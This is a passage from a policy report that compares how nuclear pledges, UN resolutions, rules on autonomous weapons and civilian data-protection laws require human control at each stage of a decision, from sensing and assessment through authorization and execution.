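A joint text would also have to settle what technology it covers. In September 2026 the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chinese officials do not seem to have adopted the term themselves. In Yang and Wang's account, only Trump uses "super intelligence" (超级智能), while Xi still talks about "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

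The US administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for all AI, but most people would take the term to mean systems far more capable than humans. The software a military adds to its warning network might be an ordinary image classifier. Washington would count that classifier as SI, but a Chinese official who took the term at face value could conclude that the understanding does not cover it.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

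The Chinese and US governments have agreed on more about how to discuss AI than about what humans must control. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September 2026. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a China-US AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with its next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

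Bessent gave more detail in a speech on November 10, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and to use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

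Much of this seems to concern commercial models rather than military systems, since testing before release is what companies do with products. "Human judgment" is a demanding term, but Bessent applied it to the technology as a whole, not to any particular decision.

The channel does not put a human at any stage of a decision. It would be useful afterwards, when one government needs to explain a machine's mistake to the other. Suppose Chinese software classed an American satellite launch as an attack and Chinese forces raised their alert level in response. A quick message could keep the United States from misreading the alert. But to send it, China would have to admit that its warning system uses AI, which it has never publicly done. Neither government has published a definition of an "AI incident" that would settle whether a false alarm counts.

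The two militaries may deal with a machine's false alarm through another route. According to the Chinese ministry's list, they also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That memorandum is separate from the AI items, and the ministry's summary of it does not mention AI. If neither arrangement clearly covers such an alarm, officials may lose time deciding which one to use.

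A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem more directly. Each government promised to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement attached a duty to the sensing stage and described the events that trigger it, although it did not promise human control. China and the United States have published nothing comparable.

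### Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on December 1, 2025. It is not binding on states, and it covers a wider range of systems than any other text on the subject.

In paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". Governments usually promise control over a decision or the actions around it, but this demand applies to the systems as a whole. If those systems include the sensors, the analysts' software, the planning tools and the launch network, paragraph 1 covers all five stages, and each is marked "implied".

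Paragraph 1 also has no equivalent of "critical", the word that lets France, the United Kingdom and the United States decide how much their 2022 formula covers. It applies to systems "including those" that integrate AI, so it also covers simpler automation. A device that fired missiles whenever it lost contact with headquarters would breach paragraph 1 even if it contained no AI. North Korea's "automatic and immediate" retaliation might also breach it, if a machine carried out the retaliation.

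A person can control a system without controlling each stage of its work. For example, the commander of a warning network controls it by setting its thresholds and being able to shut it down, but might never check an alert. The resolution doesn't define "control" or "oversight", so a government could argue that such a commander satisfies paragraph 1 for every stage from sensing to execution.

The resolution doesn't define command, control and communications systems either. The American concept of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes early-warning satellites. Chinese specialists tend to use the term mainly for the technical command software. A government that uses it that way could read the resolution as excluding the satellites, and therefore as not covering the sensing stage and perhaps part of assessment.

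Paragraph 2 urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies stating that systems that integrate AI will be subject to human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The demand for human control and oversight repeats the earlier one, but here it applies only to systems that integrate AI.

The word "initiate" is ambiguous. In its widest sense, a warning system initiates a decision every time it sends an alert that brings a president to the telephone. American warning systems generate alerts automatically, so this interpretation would prohibit equipment that has been in service for years. The Assembly more likely meant that a machine must not start nuclear use by itself. On that interpretation, the clause covers only authorization and not the stages before it. Software could still classify a tracked object, rank possible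 strikes and recommend one of them, as long as a person made the decision.

Paragraph 2 also has a narrower scope than paragraph 1 because it is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which the NPT defines as the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. A government could therefore argue that the paragraph does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. That argument is not available for the demand in paragraph 1, which names no addressee.

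The most useful word in the Assembly's text may be "operationalizing", because it asks governments to put human control into practice as well as affirm it. The Assembly also asks them to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily about their "implementation mechanisms". A government that did this properly would have to reveal something about who checks what. But the request is "without prejudice to national security", so any government can refuse on grounds that outsiders cannot examine.

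Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control, to be worked out in disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. Paragraph 4 put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026, so that its disarmament committee, the First Committee, could discuss it again.

Much of the Assembly's concern in the preamble is about the stages before the final decision. The Assembly warns of "induced distortions in decision-making environments", shorter response times, and flawed or misleading outputs. It then describes the "decision to launch" as one of the most sensitive and critical stages, with the usual emphasis on the final act.

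The preamble weakens the text by treating automation bias as something that affects training data and the design of algorithms. At a warning post, the bias that matters is an officer's tendency to accept whatever appears on the screen, and better data would do little to correct it.

The Assembly also invited governments to copy the wrong model. It took note of the Lima statement and urged "other similar explicit declarations", then took note of the French and British policy of keeping humans in control of actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions, without urging others to adopt it. A government could respond with a pledge about "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and commit itself to nothing about the earlier stages of that decision.

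### The vote and what followed

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against the resolution.

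France and the United Kingdom opposed a resolution that cites their own policy. They probably objected to the ways the resolution differs from that policy rather than to human control itself. The Assembly demanded control over entire systems, whereas their policy covers "critical" actions. It also asked governments to publish doctrine and explain how they implement it, whereas the two countries had described their practice in a working paper of their own. Finally, the resolution ties its main requests to "the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that both governments accept in principle but do not want as the frame for every discussion of their forces.

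Other votes on the same day support the idea that the nuclear wording was the problem for France and the United Kingdom. The Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in general, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against both this resolution and that day's resolution on autonomous weapons. For the United States and Russia, their votes on nuclear command therefore look like part of broader resistance to UN texts on military AI.

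Russia had another reason to vote no, because it objects to undefined terms in international texts and resolution 80/23 defines neither of its main terms. Israel could not easily accept a request that assumes it has a nuclear command system, which it has never acknowledged.

France, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, but all three discussed human control in their national reports at the NPT review conference in spring 2026. Paragraph 2 of the resolution had asked for this kind of published affirmation in a relevant forum. It had also asked for implementation mechanisms, which are harder, and neither the American nor the Russian report identifies the steps at which a human must act.

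### General texts on military AI

Resolution 80/58 mainly sets up a process. The Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss a report by the secretary-general, existing and proposed norms, and next steps. States could use these exchanges to negotiate wording on the upstream stages, but the decision contains no such wording.

The resolution continues the work of resolution 79/239 of December 2024, in which the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at all stages of its life cycle. These are the stages of a product, such as design, testing, deployment and retirement, rather than the stages of a decision. A state could test a targeting program thoroughly, deploy it lawfully and retire it on time without ever requiring anyone to check its conclusions.

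Governments have produced more specific but non-binding wording at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a Call to Action. It says that AI can shape decision-making and commits states to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. The text thus acknowledges that earlier stages influence a decision, but it assigns humans responsibility only for the decision itself.

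The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul includes the nuclear formula about "informing and executing" but goes further, calling for appropriate human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI. China, whose views on the upstream stages are harder to discover than any other government's, did not endorse the Blueprint.

Support shrank again at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its outcome document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The document affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command. The United States had endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, but it opposed resolution 80/58 in 2025 and did not endorse the Spanish text in 2026. Yet it kept its own nuclear promise throughout, which suggests that it objects less to human control than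 to negotiating about it in large groups.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration lists practices but does not require that a human make the decision. Under these practices, senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, and the people who use or approve a system should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Militaries should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

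The declaration's practices cover earlier stages of a decision than many of the nuclear pledges do. Its description of AI includes drawing conclusions and generating recommendations, which correspond to assessment and option generation. Since users must learn not to trust such outputs blindly, both stages count as "implied". But the obligation is to train people, so a state could meet it even if a trained officer had ten seconds to look at each recommendation.

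| Text | Force | Sensing | Assessment | Option generation | Authorization | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | Recommendation | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 2, clause on initiating decisions | Recommendation | Silent | Silent | Silent | Named | Silent |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Political commitment | Silent | Silent | Silent | Named | Silent |
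| REAIM Blueprint, 2024, nuclear clause | Political commitment | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Political Declaration, final text, 2023 | Political commitment | Silent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |

### The lost nuclear clause and the charge of legitimizing nuclear use

The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration included a nuclear clause with the same wording about "informing and executing" decisions, but the November version omitted it. Su and colleagues found that states without nuclear weapons had objected that the clause would legitimize nuclear use as long as a human ordered it.

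The declaration still covers nuclear forces, but the deletion removed its specific promise to keep humans in control there. The declaration's general practices apply to military AI with no exception for nuclear systems, so an endorsing state should still train the people who use AI in a warning center.

The objection is that a rule on who may decide to use a nuclear weapon presupposes that someone may. The formula makes this worse by speaking of "sovereign decisions", as if nuclear use were one more matter within a government's rights. Many states find that unacceptable, and by October 2025, 74 of them had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans using these weapons and helping or encouraging anyone to use them. A diplomat from one of these states could reasonably worry that endorsing a procedure for nuclear use may be inconsistent with that treaty.

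Defenders of the clause can point to the laws of war, which restrict how armies fight without approving of any war. Similarly, a state can ask that no machine launch a nuclear weapon and still hold that no person should. This reply seems logically right, but it is less convincing as a prediction about politics, because governments do cite procedures as proof that they are responsible owners of nuclear weapons. The United States, for example, presented its 2026 national report as part of its record of transparency.

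Later drafters tried to meet the objection with a disclaimer. The Seoul blueprint added that its nuclear clause does not prejudice the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, and France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted the blueprint with that wording. Resolution 80/23 goes much further. It begins by calling disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use and repeats "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in three of its four operative paragraphs.

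The stronger disclaimer seems to have satisfied the critics. On the day that 118 states voted for resolution 80/23, 119 voted for a resolution supporting the prohibition treaty. The totals don't prove that these were the same states, but the overlap is probably large. The stronger disclaimer may also have helped drive away the nuclear-armed states. Seoul's compromise is the more promising of the two, because it kept a clause on the upstream stages and still won the support of four nuclear-armed states.

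The objection also applies most strongly to authorization, where a text has to describe a human choosing to use nuclear weapons. A rule that a person must check the raw sensor data before anyone reports an attack describes no such choice and is meant to prevent a launch based on a false alarm. States that reject nuclear weapons entirely could support such a rule without accepting that a "sovereign decision" to use them could ever be legitimate.

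## What the rules on autonomous weapons and targeting cover

A nuclear pledge applies to a decision regardless of the equipment used to make it, but rules on conventional force mostly apply to a type of weapon. Lawyers therefore first have to establish whether a system counts as an "autonomous weapon". Such a rule doesn't cover software that falls outside the definition, even if the software supplied every address on a target list.

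### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The most detailed national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires the people who develop and buy a weapon to ensure that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A separate clause requires those who authorize or operate the weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

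The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It sets out how such weapons can get approval and doesn't ban them.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to hunt for air-defense radars in a valley for two hours. The drone picks up a signal, classifies it as a radar and dives at it. Nobody approves that particular strike. The commander exercised judgment before launch by choosing the valley, the two hours and the kind of target. Under the directive, a drone that can't complete the engagement within the intended time and area must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

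In the missile warning and the benefit claim, a person authorized something after machines had sensed and assessed it. The drone's commander authorizes before the sensing, the assessment and the choice of a particular target, and so can't be misled by a wrong classification or catch one.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official assured reporters in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In the strict sense of "in the loop", this is wrong for every weapon the directive classes as autonomous. The claim could hold in a looser sense that counts launching a drone as approval, but that sense would also cover landmines, because a person buries them.

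The Arms Control Association points out that "appropriate" has never been clearly defined, and Human Rights Watch criticized the Pentagon for leaving the word ambiguous in its 2023 revision of the directive. The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, settings and even the functions of a single weapon. A ship under attack from twenty missiles can't wait for someone to approve each interception, while a drone looking for vehicles near a town often can. That is a good argument for a flexible standard, but the flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to prove that any weapon has fallen short of it.

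### Which systems the directive reaches

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, cyber capabilities, and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, defended the cyber exclusion in an interview with DefenseScoop (2023). He said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objects that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control.

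The directive's main constraint on weapons within its scope is a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. In the first review, they verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they verify that training and interfaces have been shown to let operators exercise judgment.

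Many weapons do not need this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

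### An order to rewrite it

The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025. On June 5, 2026, President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security gave the department 90 days to update it, until early September. The department does not appear to have published a new version, so the public text is still the one from January 2023.

According to a summary of the memorandum by Small Wars Journal (2026), the Pentagon is to review the directive every year after the update, "ensuring autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This requirement differs from human judgment, because a weapon respects the chain of command if it does what an authorized commander ordered, whether or not anyone looked at the target. If the new directive replaced the old standard with this one, it would cover authorization and execution but give nobody a reason to check an assessment.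 Nothing public shows that the Pentagon intends this change.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about the short deadline and the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons, and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The 2023 directive has no category for the last of these. Horowitz, who is less worried about the update, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliable weapons, and he saw an opportunity for Congress to put the human role in decisions on force into law.

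A Senate Armed Services Committee draft for the 2027 defense act would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgment, which is stronger than requiring that weapons be designed to allow it. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would also need ways for people to supervise and stop them, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and set up a repository for failures and near misses.

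One clause, as NOTUS describes it, would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning an attack is option generation, so the clause could cover software that does not fire weapons. The committee did not explain what the judgment would consist of.

The committee was more cautious about restricting AI in the earlier stages of nuclear use. Its draft would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

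### The British version

In a policy paper published alongside its 2022 defense AI strategy, the British government calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and considers such weapons unacceptable without it. This requirement looks broader than the American one because it covers identifying targets, which is part of assessment. It is also firmer in one respect, because people must be involved, whereas the American designers only have to make judgment possible.

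In practice the two standards may require much the same thing. The British paper accepts either live supervision or setting a system's operating limits in advance as involvement. The commander who chose a valley, a time limit and a type of radar could satisfy both governments without seeing what the drone detected.

### The draft text in Geneva

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. They adopted the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. An expert group has been drafting text on autonomous weapons, and the version it circulated in May 2025 contained a definition and a standard of human control.

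The definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human intervening in those tasks. The word "engage" limits the scope most, because a system falls outside the definition if a person has to approve the attack, even if a machine does all the identifying and selecting.

For weapons that meet the definition, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term most supporters of a treaty prefer, while "context-appropriate" leaves open how much of either is required. The draft makes this somewhat more specific through practical measures, such as limits on the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers. A person who sets such limits shapes everything the weapon later does, but does so before the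 weapon has detected anything.

The definition of "autonomous weapons" is in dispute. China's 2018 definition is much narrower and would exclude nearly everything a military would want to buy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a similar lack of agreement in the United States.

### Software that nominates targets

An attack on the air defenses in the valley could also start at a headquarters, where software combines drone video, intercepted signals and phone records, and ranks 200 buildings as probable command posts. An officer approves the 37th building on the list, and a pilot drops a guided bomb on it.

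Under the Geneva definition, this attack involves no autonomous weapon, because a person intervened between the selection and the strike. Under the American directive, the bomb is at most semi-autonomous, because it hits a target that an operator selected. The software is probably not a weapon system. No senior official has to review either the bomb or the software. Yet if the software mistook a clinic for a command post, the result would be the same as if a drone had made the mistake by itself.

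Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may use autonomy to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, and prioritize those selected, "provided that operator control is retained over the decision to select". Machines can therefore sense, assess and generate options without making a weapon autonomous. The definition doesn't specify what the operator must look at before selecting a target, or for how long.

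A lawyer could argue that the rules still cover the software because the Pentagon's dictionary defines "weapon system" to include equipment related to the weapon. That argument would probably work for a program built into a tank's fire controls, but it is less convincing for a headquarters tool that serves dozens of different weapons. Even if it succeeded, the software would become part of a semi-autonomous system, which must allow for human judgment but doesn't need senior review.

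There are reasonable arguments for leaving decision-support systems out of the rules. Maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets also inform attacks, and a treaty that covered them all would be unworkable. Human analysts, like these systems, sometimes nominate the wrong buildings. Most importantly, the law of war already applies to any attack, whatever tools the attacker used. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the targets are military.

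That duty applies to the assessment stage and is legally binding on the states that joined the protocol, which do not include the United States. None of the texts on autonomous weapons covers the assessment of building 37 so directly. But the protocol was written for human planners and does not specify how far they may rely on a machine's classification. Fewer checks are also "feasible" when the list is long and time is short.

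The exclusion also creates a bad incentive. A developer can take a system out of the autonomous category, and out of senior review, by adding an approval button, even if the person who presses it has no means of checking the target. The definitions rest on the assumption that people in that position catch many errors, which is an empirical question.

| Text and its force | Sensing | Assessment | Option generation | Authorization | Execution | Software that only nominates targets |
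|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 (ministry directive) | Silent | Implied | Silent | Named | Implied | Excluded, unless part of a weapon |
| UK policy paper, 2022 (policy) | Silent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Outside the definition |
| Geneva draft, May 2025 (no force yet) | Silent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Outside the definition |
| US Senate committee draft, 2026 (no force yet) | Silent | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied | Covered when it plans attacks |

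The marks for the first three texts apply only to the weapons those texts cover. The directive gets "implied" for assessment because operators must be able to make "informed" decisions about targets and relevant personnel must be able to explain the system's data sources. It gets "implied" for execution because operators need clear procedures for switching functions off.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

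States had a chance in November to start negotiating a treaty based on the Geneva draft, and most wanted to. On October 29, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had supported the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 before opposing the one in 2025.

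The resolution has no marks for the five stages because it calls for negotiations but leaves their content open. Its broad support depended partly on the word "instrument", which can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Fewer states supported a binding text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 in favor by the middle of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). There seems to be no matching count of states against.

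But the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a mandate to complete a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years. Løvold notes that a group of seven countries wanted to finish in 2027. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines.

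The Seventh Review Conference ran from November 16 to the early hours of November 21. Its compromise lets the expert group keep drafting until 2028. The parties did not agree to negotiate a protocol and left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weakened result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

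*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement welcoming "a significant step forward" and a news report in which campaigners called the result of the talks the lowest common denominator. The ministry's description is partly justified, because the parties now have a common task and an end date. But the group had already been drafting, and the same governments that refused a treaty mandate can refuse a recommendation for a treaty in 2028.

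The undecided legal status could affect the wording too. The broadest language in the nuclear texts appears in non-binding documents, and governments may likewise accept a stricter standard of control in guidelines than in a binding protocol. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW by majority vote, as others did for nuclear weapons in 2017. They could then write a broader definition, but the countries that build many of the weapons would probably not take part.

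Neither route would cover software that nominates targets unless negotiators changed the definition. The news report that Ziegler reproduces describes the weapons at issue as able to kill "without a human giving the final order to fire". A weapon would not fit that description if a person gave the final order, regardless of what happened before it.

### Control or judgment

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants people to control both the selection of targets and the attack. During the conference, it urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Since 2021 it has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those designed to target people. For all others, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and a human supervisor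 who can step in.

It argues that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon approves a general profile, such as "radar of this type", without knowing exactly which object the weapon will strike, or when and where. But the law of war requires judgments about particular circumstances, so someone has to be able to notice when those circumstances change. For example, a radar beside an empty road may be a lawful target in the morning but not at noon, if a bus full of civilians has stopped next to it.

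This position would bind more stages of a decision than any other in the Geneva talks. Control over selection covers assessment, option generation and authorization, while supervision covers execution. But the ICRC's treaty proposal applies only to weapons that apply force without human intervention. The ICRC has raised concerns about decision-support systems separately, so the treaty would give no new duties to the officer who approves building 37.

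Horowitz and others in the American debate put more weight on what happens before a battle. In a 2015 primer, Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, divided human control into three parts: informed decisions about using a weapon, enough information to know that its use is lawful, and proper design, testing and training. Homing missiles have struck targets without live human control for decades, and few people regard them as out of control. Users know what these missiles do because engineers tested them.

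Testing has an advantage over live approval because it can improve assessments without involving a person in each one. A tester who runs a classifier on thousands of images can discover that it confuses clinics with command posts, while an officer who has thirty seconds to review one image may not. But opponents adapt and battlefields change, so a weapon may meet conditions that nobody tested. To reduce this risk, the directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" and monitoring after fielding.

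Of the five stages, the American standard mainly governs authorization. Most of its other duties apply to engineers, trainers and reviewers, who finish much of their work before sensing begins. But the argument for those duties applies whether or not a machine releases the weapon. If people exercise much of their judgment during testing and training, the software that ranks 200 buildings needs testing and training as much as the drone does, and the directive gives no reason for treating it differently.

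Russia's complaint that "meaningful human control" is undefined is partly justified. Governments use such phrases for arrangements as different as a live veto and a time limit set the day before. If a treaty relied on those phrases, every party could be convinced that it complies and that its rivals don't.

The law of war has always relied on terms that need interpretation, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm to civilians, and states have given them meaning through manuals, training and trials. Russia could help define the terms it finds too vague, but it voted against the resolution that called for negotiations. Its 2024 reply to the UN covers only authorization and execution, and the voluntary guidelines it prefers would not legally bind it at any stage.

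## What civilian laws and court rulings cover

Long before governments made pledges about military AI, civilian lawmakers addressed cases in which a person approves a machine's conclusions. A French law of 1978 barred companies and authorities from judging a person's behavior based solely on an automated profile, and an EU directive of 1995 spread a similar rule across Europe. Unlike most of the nuclear pledges, several of today's civilian rules are binding, and people can go to court over them.

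Some civilian laws protect a person only if no human took part in the decision, so their protection depends largely on what counts as taking part. Others set requirements for the system that apply whether or not someone signs off on the result.

### When no human decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers only decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. The article expressly includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's finances, health, behavior or other personal traits.

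A company or agency can make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it and lays down safeguards, or the person affected has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

If the benefit agency's software suspends a housing payment by itself, Article 22 applies, and the agency needs a law that authorizes the practice. The agency could instead have an officer approve each suspension without opening the file. It can then argue that a person made the decision. If a court agrees, the prohibition no longer applies, and the claimant also loses the right under Article 22 to human intervention.

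In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities warn companies not to fabricate human involvement. They expect a reviewer to have the authority to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't binding, but courts have reached similar conclusions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had made the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic, and it applied Article 22.

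In that case, Uber had to show what its employees did. This mattered because a claimant can't know whether an officer spent ten minutes or two seconds on a file.

Article 22 is rated "named" for authorization because it concerns the decision itself. It is rated "implied" for assessment because a decision must not rest on a profile alone, so a human has to add something to what the profile shows. It does not address the other stages.

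### The British test

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules have been fully in force since February 5, 2026.

The UK's rules allow much more automation than the EU's. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would lose the right to a human decision except for decisions that use "special category" data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A British agency could therefore let software suspend a claimant's housing payment, as long as it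 told the claimant, heard any objections and provided a human on request. If the software used the claimant's medical records, the stricter rule would apply.

Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. An officer who approves a suspension because of a risk score is therefore less likely to count as meaningfully involved than one who has read the payroll records. LOTI and Shoosmiths conclude in *Humans in the lead* (2026) that human review must be more than a "token gesture" and should be timely and competent.

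With Parliament's approval, ministers could still change what counts as meaningful human involvement by making regulations listing cases that do or don't qualify. They could rule out approvals given without opening the file, or declare that a single click is enough.

The same section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision".

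An opportunity to intervene is a much weaker standard than involvement. An analyst who watches 200 results scroll past and could stop any of them has had that opportunity each time, but is at best a human on the loop. Parliament set this standard, its lowest, for the services whose work outsiders are least able to check.

### Duties that attach to the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for assessing benefit claims and creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision.

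These duties still apply when an officer signs the decision. They were written with decision-support systems in mind, and Article 14 covers assessment and option generation more explicitly than any nuclear pledge does. But it doesn't generally require a person to make the decision. A human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, can be enough, and then Article 22 of the GDPR becomes relevant again. An agency that adds an officer to avoid Article 22 still has to comply with Article 14, and it has to comply with both if it removes the officer.

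Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera in a train station that matches passengers' faces to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule explicitly requires a human check at the assessment stage, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides what to do next. The Lima statement, by contrast, protects only the final decision.

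The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are the fields in which authorities have the most use for face recognition.

Developers can also take some systems out of the high-risk category, for instance if they only perform a preparatory task for an assessment and pose no significant risk. This exemption could have left a large gap in the Act's coverage, because almost any early step in a decision could pass as preparatory. The Act limits the gap by keeping every listed system that profiles people in the high-risk category.

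Canada's directive on automated decision-making, first issued in 2019, binds federal departments. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, so a department can't avoid it by adding an approval step. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but at the upper two, people must take part at defined points in the process and a human must make the final decision. Departments must also check that the data are accurate and up to date. That duty would help the claimant whose employer filed a month's wages late, though a check of the whole database could easily miss one late entry.

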